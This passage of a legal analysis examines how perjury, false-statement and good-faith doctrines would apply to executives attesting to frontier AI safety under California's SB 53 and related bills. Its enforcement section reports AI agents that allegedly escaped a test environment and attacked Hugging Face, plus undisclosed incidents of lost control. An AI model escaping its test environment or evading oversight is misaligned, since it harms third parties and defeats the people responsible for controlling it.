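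The federal and California perjury statutes define the guilty state of mind differently. An officer who signs a risk estimate without having any opinion about it does not believe it, which is enough to meet the federal definition. But she doesn't know it is false, which California's statute requires prosecutors to prove. In *People v. Hagen* (1998), Justice Kathryn Werdegar drew a similar distinction about a state tax law. She wrote that a taxpayer who recklessly fails to check his return might not believe it is correct and yet not know it is wrong.

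Each of these provisions also requires the lie to be material. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 2640* (2025), defines information as material if it would probably influence the outcome of the proceedings. A safety report, unlike a trial, has no "outcome" in this sense, so the judge would have to give the jury another definition. The officer can't defend herself by claiming she didn't realize the false part was important.

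California has a stricter rule for some reports. Under the California Penal Code's *Section 129* (2011), anyone legally required to make a report under oath commits perjury if they deliver it knowing it is false "in any particular". The section does not include the word "material", so an officer who knowingly misdated one test in a long report could technically be guilty. It is unclear whether a report signed only under penalty of perjury counts as "under oath".

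### How to prove that someone lied about an opinion

Witnesses have long tried to protect themselves by calling their testimony an opinion. Jack Dixon drove an ambulance that collided with a car at an intersection, and he testified at two trials about the damages. Each time he said he couldn't give an exact speed but "would estimate" 20 to 30 miles an hour. After the second trial, he swore in an affidavit that the ambulance had been going faster than 50 and that his testimony had been false. Prosecutors charged him with perjury, and the car's driver testified that he estimated the ambulance's speed at about 50.

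Dixon argued that the other driver had contradicted him only about the speed. He said nobody had directly contradicted his claim about what he estimated, since no witness can know what another person is thinking. In *People v. Dixon*, Justice Dooling rejected this argument because it would let any liar escape by adding "in my opinion". He held that prosecutors need one witness who contradicts the underlying facts, plus other evidence that the defendant didn't hold the opinion he swore to. In this case, the other evidence was Dixon's affidavit and his admissions to the police.

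In an AI case, evidence of the officer's opinion might be easier to find than evidence against the underlying facts. Suppose she swears that she believes the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but a month earlier she wrote to a colleague, "It's more like 1 in 50, but we can't put that in the filing." That message serves the same purpose as Dixon's affidavit. Contradicting the underlying facts is much harder, because nobody can see a 1 in 10,000 risk the way the other driver saw the ambulance.

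A prosecutor would answer that the relevant fact is the officer's belief, since that is what she swore to, and that her own message contradicts her sworn statement. This argument is strong under the federal statute but a little weaker in California, where Dooling described the crime as swearing to a belief in a fact that the speaker "knows does not exist". A California court might therefore want some evidence that the risk really was higher, such as a test result that rules out the sworn figure.

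### Misleading statements that are literally true

Samuel Bronston's company made films in Europe and kept dozens of foreign bank accounts. After it sought bankruptcy protection, a lawyer questioned him under oath about its assets. Bronston truthfully denied having any Swiss bank accounts. When the lawyer asked whether he had ever had one, he replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. His answer implied that he hadn't, and a jury convicted him of perjury.

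The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that in casual conversation people might take Bronston's answer as a denial. But Section 1621 makes it a crime to state something one doesn't believe, and Bronston believed what he said. The statute doesn't cover a true statement that implies something false, even if the witness chose it to mislead. Burger thought a lawyer who gets an evasive answer should notice and ask again. The Justice Department summarizes the rule the same way in *1753. Perjury Cases*, part of a manual for federal prosecutors: jurors consider whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he meant to divert the questioner.

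Suppose an officer swears that "the model passed our tests for cyberattacks, chemical weapons, sabotage and deception" but leaves out two biological tests it failed. Investors could call this a half-truth under Rule 10b-5, and California's Attorney General could call it misleading under SB 53, but it probably isn't perjury under *Bronston*.

Burger's reasoning suits a witness better than someone filling in a form. He noted that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing false impressions because the person who creates them usually "selects and arranges the representations", while lawyers largely control what information comes out under cross-examination. An officer who drafts an attestation also selects and arranges what it contains, and nobody asks her follow-up questions. A prosecutor could argue that *Bronston* therefore shouldn't protect her, but the argument would probably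 fail because Burger started from the words of the statute, which are the same for a written declaration as for testimony.

Regulators can do more about misleading omissions than prosecutors can. Burger discussed a hypothetical witness who entered a store 50 times but says he entered it five times. Burger doubted that this would be even technically true if the witness had been asked how many times he went in. So a form that requires the officer to "state how many tests the model failed" leaves her much less room to mislead than one that says "describe the testing". A regulator could also make her swear that the statement leaves out nothing material, as the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would certify. Leaving out the two failed tests would then make that assurance false.

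In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court extended similar protection to people who aren't under oath. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000, then $20,000, then $89,000 from one bank. After the bank failed, a company collecting its loans for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation billed him $269,120.58, including interest. On the phone, Thompson disputed the amount and said he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under Section 1014 of Title 18, which prohibits false statements meant to influence the Corporation and various lenders. Two lower courts let the conviction stand, reasoning that his words were at least misleading.

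Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a misleading statement wasn't enough. "False" means "not true", and some misleading statements are true. He repeated an example from the oral argument, in which a doctor tells a patient he has done a hundred of these surgeries and doesn't mention that 99 of those patients died. Congress often writes "false or misleading" when it wants to cover both, but in Section 1014 it wrote only "false".

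The decision offers limited protection because the Court also agreed that context helps determine whether a statement is false. Thompson conceded that "I borrowed $110,000" would have been false as an answer to "did you borrow $269,000?" In Justice Samuel Alito's example, a girl who has eaten all 12 cookies answers "I ate three" when her mother asks whether she ate them all. In context she means only three, so her answer is false. Alito saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and ones that are merely misleading. The Court left it to the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find Thompson's statements false.

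SB 53 contains the word "misleading," but the perjury statutes don't. A developer can therefore violate SB 53 with a sentence that would not be perjury if an officer swore to it.

### When the required statement is ambiguous

An officer may also escape a false-statement charge because the words she had to use have more than one reasonable meaning. The leading recent case is the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Robert V.A. Harra, Jr* (2021). Wilmington Trust, a bank, made short-term loans for construction projects. Borrowers paid interest every month and owed the principal after two or three years. During the financial crisis, many couldn't repay the principal on time. If a borrower was still paying interest and the bank was arranging an extension, the bank did not count the loan as "past due" in its reports to regulators. Of the $296.6 million in loans that had matured without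 full repayment, it reported $8.5 million as past due. A jury convicted four former executives of making false statements under Section 1001 and related laws.

The Third Circuit reversed those convictions. The Securities and Exchange Commission had told banks to report loans that were "contractually past due". Wilmington Trust's contracts let it extend a loan "repeatedly and for any length of time" without notifying anyone. Another regulator had published guidance that an informally extended loan was not past due. The trial judge had ruled that the executives could use that guidance only to show good faith, not to dispute that the reports were false.

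The Third Circuit held that when a reporting requirement is ambiguous, prosecutors must prove either that their interpretation is the only objectively reasonable one or that the statement was false under every reasonable interpretation. The jury decides which interpretations are reasonable. The court based this rule on due process, which entitles people to fair warning of what the law makes a crime. Four other federal appeals courts had already reached similar conclusions. The court still allowed the executives to be retried on charges that they had extended loans in bulk to hide the bank's problems.

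In *Statement of U.S. Attorney David C. Weiss*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Delaware objected that the rule protects even a defendant who never believed in the reasonable interpretation and "intended to lie to the regulators all along". The court had accepted that consequence. In an earlier case, it had reversed the conviction of a man who thought he was lying to a federal agent about who had given him some money. The money had come from an undercover agent, so his statement was accidentally true, and a speaker's dishonesty doesn't make a true statement false.

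This rule could make it very hard to prosecute an officer for falsely swearing that a model poses "no unreasonable risk". In the earlier example, the model's expected benefits far outweigh its catastrophic risk, but its developer skipped a cheap safeguard that would have halved that risk. The officer's statement is true if "unreasonable" means that the risk outweighs the benefits, but false if it means that the developer skipped a precaution worth its cost. Under *Harra*, a jury that considers both meanings reasonable has to acquit her, even if prosecutors have an email in which she calls skipping the safeguard indefensible.

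A statutory definition would remove this defence. It would not settle how large the risk is, because *Harra* concerns the meaning of words, not disputes about facts. California courts don't have to follow the Third Circuit, but the due process guarantee behind the rule also applies to the states, so an officer on trial there would surely make the same argument.

*Harra* is also relevant to silence. Section 1001 makes it a crime to conceal a material fact as well as to misstate one, but this offers only a limited way around *Thompson*, because courts have reversed concealment convictions when the government's rules didn't make clear what the defendant had to disclose. A law that requires developers to report "every test on which the model exceeded a threshold" would support a concealment charge much better than one that requires them to be transparent about risk.

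### Swearing to what nobody can know

Section 125 of the California Penal Code treats people who state something without qualification, when they don't know whether it is true, as if they had known it was false. Nobody can know that a new AI model poses no unreasonable risk. So it seems that any officer who swore to this without qualification would commit perjury, even if she had tested the model carefully and believed the statement.

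That is hard to reconcile with what Senator Scott Wiener told opponents of SB 1047 while the bill still contained a penalty of perjury. He wrote, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," and added, "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Brookings quoted his response and supported it by citing the requirement that a defendant know the statement was false, but did not mention Section 125.

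The California Supreme Court had dealt with the apparent conflict in 1898. Carl Von Tiedeman was on trial for trying to record a forged deed for land in San Francisco. His defence was that a woman had fooled him by posing as the owner, Harriet Christy. A lawyer showed him a photograph and asked if this was the woman he had met. He answered, "Certainly." Prosecutors decided that the photograph showed somebody else and charged him with perjury. The judge in the perjury trial told the jurors that a person can believe something untrue but can't know it. Under that instruction, they could convict Von Tiedeman if the photograph showed another woman, because he had sworn without qualification to something he didn't know.

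In *People v. Von Tiedeman*, Justice Garoutte reversed the conviction because these instructions would turn honest mistakes into crimes. The legislature didn't mean to imprison a witness who swears that he saw John Smith on Saturday night when he really saw him on Sunday, or saw John Jones. Garoutte read Section 125 together with the word "willfully" in Section 118 as requiring the speaker to make the statement "with the consciousness that he did not know that it was true" and to intend others to accept it as fact.

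Later courts have kept this interpretation, and Werdegar quoted it with approval in 1998. The Judicial Council of California also tells judges to instruct jurors that a defendant who actually believed the statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. If the evidence supports it and one side asks, the judge can add a sentence based on Section 125, which says that making an unqualified statement without knowing whether it is true is the same as stating a known falsehood. That sentence leaves out Garoutte's point about the speaker's awareness, which a defence lawyer would want the judge to include.

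Carelessness falls in between. Garoutte quoted treatises saying that a witness who honestly believes his testimony doesn't commit perjury, even if he could easily have found out that it was false. *People v. Bass* (1959) is stricter. Ralph Bass, on trial for possessing narcotics, testified that a Dr. McCowan had prescribed them after an operation on his finger that day. McCowan had never met him, and the operation had taken place months earlier. Bass claimed that he had been drunk at the time and had relied on what the prescription form said. Justice Fourt thought he was lying, but added that speaking "rashly and recklessly" about something he didn't know to be true might well be perjury. Fourt contrasted this with a witness who "justifiably believed" his own statements. If the belief has to be justified, an officer who sincerely trusts her model but never read the test reports could be committing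 perjury. The current jury instruction doesn't require justification, so she probably wouldn't be convicted under it, though a jury might doubt that she really held the belief.

### The officer who signs without a qualification

Wiener was right about mistakes, since an officer who reads the evidence, concludes that the risk is acceptable and turns out to be wrong has not committed perjury in California. His remark about predictions is incomplete, because a prediction can be perjury if the person swearing to it knows she has no basis for it.

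The hardest case is an officer who is both honest and well informed. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is acceptable, and she swears that "the model poses no unreasonable risk". Unlike Von Tiedeman, who thought he recognized the woman in the photograph, she is aware that she doesn't know whether her statement is true. If she also expects the public to take it as established fact, her conduct comes close to the crime as Garoutte described it.

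She can answer that she believed the statement, which is a defence under the model instruction. She can also answer that readers understand any sentence about "unreasonable risk" as a judgment, not an unqualified statement of fact. Both answers seem likely to succeed, but she would be making them to a jury. She could have avoided the problem by writing "Based on the tests listed below, I believe that the model poses no unreasonable risk, though the tests can't rule it out." That qualification removes the danger under Section 125, but it doesn't protect her if she doesn't hold the belief, as Dixon's case shows.

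Under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, an officer who certified the basis for "reasonable assurance" would not have been claiming to know that the model was safe.

California law is less clear about an officer who has no idea whether the model is safe, swears that it is, and happens to be right. Garoutte wrote that a witness who knows he is ignorant is "equally guilty" if his evidence turns out to be true. Werdegar wrote a century later that perjury under Section 118 requires proof of falsity. On Garoutte's view, prosecutors have to prove only that the officer knew she had no basis for what she swore, while on Werdegar's they also have to prove that the catastrophic risk really was unreasonable, which may be impossible.

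Werdegar's view is probably the safer guide, since it is more recent and the statute refers to "proof of falsity". But neither justice had to decide the point. Garoutte was correcting instructions about honest mistakes, and Werdegar was interpreting a tax statute by comparing it with perjury. A legislature could avoid the question by requiring the officer to swear that she has read the test reports, which is true or false regardless of the risk.

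### Proof and prosecution

Perjury is harder to prove than most crimes because the law requires extra evidence. Under the California Penal Code, a jury can't convict if the only proof that the statement was false is one other person's testimony. If an officer swears that a model passed a test and an engineer testifies that it failed, her testimony alone isn't enough. Prosecutors would also need something like the test log or a second engineer's testimony. Indirect evidence counts, although the court in *Dixon* had earlier required direct evidence from at least one witness.

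A federal perjury charge under Section 1621 traditionally requires two witnesses, or one witness and independent corroboration. Sections 1001 and 1623 have no such requirement. An officer's lie to a federal agency can therefore be easier to prosecute if the government ignores the oath and charges her with making a false statement under Section 1001.

California's jurors must also agree unanimously on which statement was false. If six think an officer lied about the biological tests and six think she lied about the cyberattack tests, they can't convict her. An officer who signs a false declaration but never gives it to anyone hasn't completed the crime, though a court may convict her of attempting it. If an officer tries to correct a false statement after filing it, jurors may treat the attempt as evidence that she never meant to deceive, which gives anyone who discovers an error in a safety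 attestation a strong reason to report it quickly.

Brookings says perjury is "rarely charged and even more rarely convicted" because intent is hard to prove. It gives no figures for how rare these cases are, or for how many involve companies' written reports rather than court testimony. Brookings also suggests that removing the penalty of perjury from SB 1047 might not have made much difference. The final bill relied on "existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", as Nathan Calvin puts it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

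The general rate of prosecution is a poor guide to an AI executive's risk, though. Most false testimony does limited harm and leaves little written evidence of what the witness believed. An AI company's files would contain much more of that evidence, and a prosecutor would have strong reason to read them if the company's model helped to kill 50 people. Brookings reports a related worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use SB 1047's perjury clause as a weapon against developers.

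## What the good-faith defence protects

Almost any officer accused of making a false safety statement will answer that she acted in good faith. Courts use that phrase for at least three defences. One requires only that she believed what she said, another that she also wasn't reckless, and a third that her belief was reasonable. California's SB 53 protects only honest beliefs that were also reasonable.

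### Honest belief, however unreasonable

John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing federal income tax returns after 1979. He had attended seminars held by people who thought the income tax was invalid, and said he had concluded that wages were not income. Prosecutors charged him with wilfully failing to file returns and wilfully evading tax. The trial judge told the jurors that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defence, and they convicted him.

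In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court overturned Cheek's convictions. Justice Byron White reasoned that tax law is so complicated that Congress had meant to punish only people who knew their duty and chose to break it. A sincere misunderstanding was therefore a defence, however unreasonable. White added that the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the more likely jurors are to decide that the defendant simply disagreed with a law he understood. He also held that the defence did not cover Cheek's view that the tax was unconstitutional, because someone who has studied a law and rejected it knows what it requires. A second jury later convicted Cheek.

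California's perjury law also excuses a sincere mistake. An officer who trusts her model for a foolish reason, such as its constant politeness to her, therefore has a defence if the jury believes her.

### What the speaker thought at the time

The False Claims Act, the federal law used in the hospice cases, is stricter. It covers people who knew a claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid, which limited what they paid to a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. According to the whistleblowers, Safeway charged nearly all its cash customers $10 for a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug but reported a usual price of $81 to $109.

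The pharmacies won in the lower courts by arguing that "usual and customary" could reasonably mean the price before discounts. Those courts held that it didn't matter whether anyone at the pharmacies had read the phrase that way when they submitted the claims. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that what mattered was what the pharmacies had believed at the time, so a reading their lawyers found later couldn't help them.

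Thomas compared the phrase to a road sign that says "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver who sees only the sign might not know how fast is too fast. But if a police officer told him that morning that anything over 50 was unreasonable, and all the cars around him are doing 48, he has a good idea. "Unreasonable risk" is a very similar phrase. A developer's claim that nobody knows what it means would be weak if a regulator had explained it to the company in writing, or if the company's own staff had been applying a definition for months.

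Recklessness is harder to apply to a forecast. Thomas described reckless defendants as people who know there is a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their claims are false and submit them anyway. An officer who is 90 percent sure that a model is acceptably safe knows there is a 10 percent chance she is wrong. Calling her reckless would be odd if she writes "we are fairly confident", because she has told readers about that chance. The accusation is much stronger if she writes that the matter is beyond doubt.

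*SuperValu* doesn't overrule *Harra*, the bank case in which prosecutors had to disprove every reasonable reading of an ambiguous reporting rule. *Harra* was a criminal case about whether a statement was false at all, while *SuperValu* concerned only what the defendants knew. An officer might therefore be able to rely on a reading she never held when fighting a criminal charge, but not when trying to show that she acted innocently in a False Claims Act case.

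### Belief that is both honest and reasonable

Section 11 of the Securities Act sets a higher standard for directors and others responsible for a registration statement. A director escapes liability for a false statement by proving that, after a reasonable investigation, he had reasonable grounds to believe it was true and did believe it. Lawyers call this the due-diligence defence. The company issuing the shares can't use it, so the company can be liable for a factual error it made honestly and carefully.

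*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) shows how demanding this is. BarChris built bowling alleys, and its filing contained false figures and other errors. Two of the directors were the company's founders, men with little education who may never have read the document. The judge held them liable anyway, because a director who signs a filing has to investigate it even if he can't understand it. Another, an outside director, had joined the board about a month earlier. His defence also failed for most of the filing, because he had believed the officers' assurances without checking them.

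The table applies each standard to an officer whose safety statement turns out to be false or misleading.

| What the officer did | Honest belief (*Cheek*) | No knowledge or recklessness (*SuperValu*) | Honest and reasonable belief (SB 53; Section 11 directors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied good evidence and reached the wrong conclusion | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Believed the statement after carelessly misreading a test report | Protected | Protected, unless she was reckless | Exposed |
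| Believed it, but knew of a serious warning and didn't check | Protected, if the jury accepts that she believed it | Probably exposed | Exposed |
| Didn't believe it, though her lawyers later found a reading that made it true | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

### What California's exception covers

The false-statement rule in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't contain the word "knowingly", so an honest developer may have to rely on the good-faith exception, which requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. Suppose a chief scientist tells an interviewer that her model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and she sincerely believes this because it refused the ten questions she typed in. She spoke in good faith, but the exception probably wouldn't protect the company, because ten refusals are too little evidence to make her claim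 reasonable.

The company could still win. The Attorney General would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, and if a California court followed *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion would not be false just because it was wrong. But the opinion could easily be misleading, because the speaker's reason for it is much weaker than listeners would assume.

The exception is broader than *Omnicare* in one respect, because it covers statements of fact as well as opinions. If an engineer swaps two test scores and the company publishes the wrong one after its usual checks, the company has made a false statement of fact. It would probably have a good-faith defence under SB 53, whereas an issuer that made the same error in a registration statement would have none.

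The good-faith exception applies only to the subdivision on false statements. SB 53 separately requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own safety framework, with no such exception. So a developer that misreads its framework and skips a required safeguard might be excused for saying it had complied, but not for skipping the safeguard.

"Reasonable" also describes the statement, not the model or the decision to release it. A company that writes "we ran no biological tests and consider the risk high" has made an honest, reasonable statement about a reckless release. The more confident a statement is, the more evidence a company needs to make it reasonably, so a developer can help itself by claiming less.

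The text leaves two practical questions open. The first is whether the exception still protects a company that learns a statement on its website is wrong and doesn't take it down. The exception depends on the circumstances when the statement "was made", which favors the developer, although repeating the statement in a new report would surely count as making it again. The second is who has to prove good faith. People who rely on an exception usually have to prove that they qualify for it, and a developer has the records, so the burden would probably fall on the developer.

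### Why California added it

*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, says he turned SB 53 into a transparency bill to follow the recommendations of a working group that Governor Newsom had convened. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, says the late amendments that added the exception narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. An audit would have been one way to find out whether a company's stated belief was reasonable, so removing audits fits awkwardly with adding the exception.

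The committee's wording also differs slightly from the law's. The committee described the amendment as clarifying that a false or misleading statement "does not include" one made reasonably and in good faith. Under that wording, a developer could argue that the Attorney General must prove bad faith or unreasonableness as part of his case. The enacted text is instead an exception to a ban, which is better for the Attorney General.

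Nobody seems to have argued much about the exception in public. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained in a joint letter that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They wanted at least 60 days to fix violations before the state could enforce the law, which would have helped them more than a defence they had to win in court. Anthropic, in its letter of support, praised the bill for making companies "publicly accountable" for the commitments in their frameworks. Neither letter discusses the exception, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported more generally that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

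The best argument for the exception is that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. A chief executive doesn't have to discuss catastrophic risk on a podcast, and if an honest mistake could lead to a fine, his lawyers will advise against it. The public would then learn less about what developers think. But the requirement that statements be reasonable weakens this argument, because a cautious lawyer will still worry about how a court would judge an unprepared remark.

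### What is left for the federal exception to do

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a good-faith exception that looks redundant. Even without it, a developer breaks the rule only if it "knowingly" makes "an inaccurate statement about, or convey[s] a false impression regarding" a required subject.

"Knowingly" may apply only to inaccurate statements, not to false impressions. A developer could then break the law by accidentally giving a false impression, but the exception would protect a developer that had been careful. Courts try to read a statute so that every clause has an effect, which supports this reading. The grammar counts against it, because an adverb before two parallel verbs normally applies to both.

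Alternatively, the exception may protect harmless inaccuracies. The bill doesn't require an inaccuracy to be material, so a developer that writes "about 500 questions" when it knows there were 487 has arguably made a knowingly inaccurate statement, though not in bad faith. The same is true of a developer that describes a dangerous test vaguely because the details would help an attacker, knowing that readers may picture something less alarming. On this reading, the exception excuses some of the inaccuracies that the word "materially" excludes in California's law.

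The wording of the exception closely follows SB 53, so the most likely explanation is that the drafters borrowed it and added "knowingly" without thinking about how the two would fit together. "Knowingly" is enough to protect honest developers, but if Congress wants to require reasonable care, it should delete that word and keep the exception.

### What makes a risk judgment reasonable

None of these texts defines "reasonable under the circumstances". Older cases suggest what a court would consider.

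A developer will probably first argue that its competitors do the same. Judge Learned Hand considered this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led careful captains to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required. He held the tugs' owner liable.

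Hand's caution seems even more appropriate for frontier AI, because a handful of companies set the industry's practice and each has a commercial reason to keep testing quick. The legislature also found, in SB 53, that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It would be strange for a court to treat the practice that prompted the law as proof of compliance with it.

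But a court has little else to use as a benchmark. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. A developer that does less than its competitors will therefore find it very hard to show that its judgment was reasonable. One that does as much as they do has some evidence that its judgment was reasonable, but that evidence is not conclusive.

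Expert advice supports the defence if the expert knew the relevant facts. In *BarChris*, the outside director could rely on the figures that the company's auditors had certified, but not on his colleagues' assurances about the rest of the filing. By analogy, an officer could reasonably rely on an outside laboratory's report about biological weapons if the laboratory is competent and tested the model that the company released. She couldn't rely on that report for cyberattacks, or keep relying on it after her own staff found a mistake in it. Her own safety team probably knows more about the model than any outsider, but its members work for the company that wants to release it.

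A written method makes a judgment easier to defend because a court can follow the steps. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 discussed earlier came from multiplying three guesses, one of which contradicted the company's own measurements. If the officer had written down her reasons for each number before the release, someone might have caught the mistake. Even if no one had, a court could see where she went wrong and whether a careful person could have made the same error. Notes written after an investigation begins are much weaker evidence, for the reason Thomas gave in *SuperValu*. A detailed record can also hurt a company, because careful arithmetic won't make up for a starting number that nobody believed.

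Most cases would probably depend on how the company responded to internal dissent. A company doesn't act unreasonably just because one of its experts disagrees, or it could hardly ever say anything about AI risk. Suppose the biological testing team thinks the risk is ten times higher than the officer's figure. She might address the objection by commissioning a new test or explaining in writing why she finds it unconvincing, or she might avoid it by moving the release meeting to a day when the team leader is away. A court could assess any of these responses without deciding who was right about the risk.

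### Avoiding bad news

An officer might try to protect her good-faith defence by avoiding evidence that her judgment is wrong. The Supreme Court dealt with this tactic in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one and copied almost everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's, and he found no infringement.

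Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known about the patent. The Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge, and Justice Samuel Alito set out two requirements for it: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both. It had no obvious reason to withhold information from its lawyer except to be able to claim ignorance later.

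A developer could easily repeat Pentalpha's trick by hiring an outside evaluator, hiding the internal test that the model failed, and then quoting the evaluator's clean report. It could also cancel a test because everyone expected a bad result.

Wilful blindness is a demanding standard, though. "High probability" refers to the hidden fact, so an officer doesn't have to think a catastrophe is likely. She is wilfully blind if she cancels the biological test because she thinks the model would probably fail it. If she never thought of running the test, she was careless, not wilfully blind. The distinction would matter under the FRONTIER Act's "knowingly" rule, but it matters much less under SB 53, because a developer that avoids a test it expects to fail will struggle to show that its assurance was reasonable.

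### Whose belief counts

If a chief executive sincerely believes that a model is acceptably safe and the safety team doesn't, a court has to decide what the company believed. Courts have disagreed about how to combine what different employees know.

The broadest approach comes from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that at once using several checks, each for less than that amount. The bank argued that no single employee had known both the facts and the rule. The First Circuit upheld a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, because a company shouldn't benefit from having its knowledge spread across employees who do different parts of the work.

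Other courts have been wary of using this approach to prove fraud. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a contractor assured the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest. The D.C. Circuit held that the government couldn't prove the contractor knew this was false by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from different employees. In securities fraud cases, courts often look to the people who made or approved the statement, or supplied the information for it. Judge Richard Posner noted an exception in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, a court could infer that somebody senior knew the claim was false, without identifying who.

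Combining what different employees know works better for facts than for opinions. If one engineer knows that the model failed a test and another knows that the published report lists the test as passed, it seems fair to say that the company knew the report was wrong. But if the safety team puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and the chief executive puts it at 1 in 10,000, combining their beliefs shows that the company knows its experts disagree, not that it believes the risk is 1 in 1,000.

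Under SB 53, a sincere chief executive might satisfy the good-faith half of the exception even if the safety team never changed its mind. The team's view would still be among the "circumstances" a court considers when deciding whether the statement was reasonable, probably even if nobody had shown it to the chief executive. California's Civil Code treats a principal as having notice of what its agent knows and should have passed on, and a safety team should pass on a warning about catastrophe. If a manager deliberately kept the warning from the chief executive so that she could speak with a clear conscience, the company would have trouble claiming good faith.

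### Enforcement so far

No public case under SB 53's false-statement rule appears to have reached a court by early December 2026. The first prominent accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached the high-risk threshold, and the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

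OpenAI said it had complied and the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in its safety report on the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation particularly embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He told Fortune that a company basically has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

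OpenAI's explanation appeared alongside the model, so its lawyers didn't invent it after the accusation. That supports a finding of good faith, though messages from before the release would be better evidence of how its staff understood the framework. Whether the reading was reasonable depends on the framework's wording and how OpenAI applied it to earlier models. If OpenAI was wrong about what the framework required, the exception would cover only its claim to have complied. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

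Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, but under older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The case concerns a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. Bonta had served a subpoena on the company in September while monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

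Some of the allegations would fit SB 53 if the statements concerned catastrophic risk. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That would be a half-truth if readers took the 27 for a full count, though the difference could be innocent, for example if the public figure used a narrower definition of an incident. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight but "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. A company would have trouble showing good faith if it ignored the signs, but if it missed them, it might have spoken honestly and would then have to show that its assurance was reasonable.

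OpenAI disputes that it deserves to be singled out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that OpenAI had made a "transparent effort" to understand it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point relies on industry practice, which appears to be relevant but not decisive under *The T.J. Hooper*.

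Bonta may have had good reason to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law. California courts have long held that the state can win under it without proving that a business meant to deceive anyone, and it has no good-faith exception like SB 53's. The penalty is at most $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so Bonta would need 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But a court could find that many violations from a widely read safety page if it counted each person the page misled.

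## Safety assurances that have been tested by prosecutors and regulators

Companies in other industries have long vouched for the safety of reactors, aircraft and computer networks, and governments have accused some of them of lying. In each case the government had to choose whether to challenge the company's safety judgment or the facts behind it.

### What Davis-Besse told its regulator

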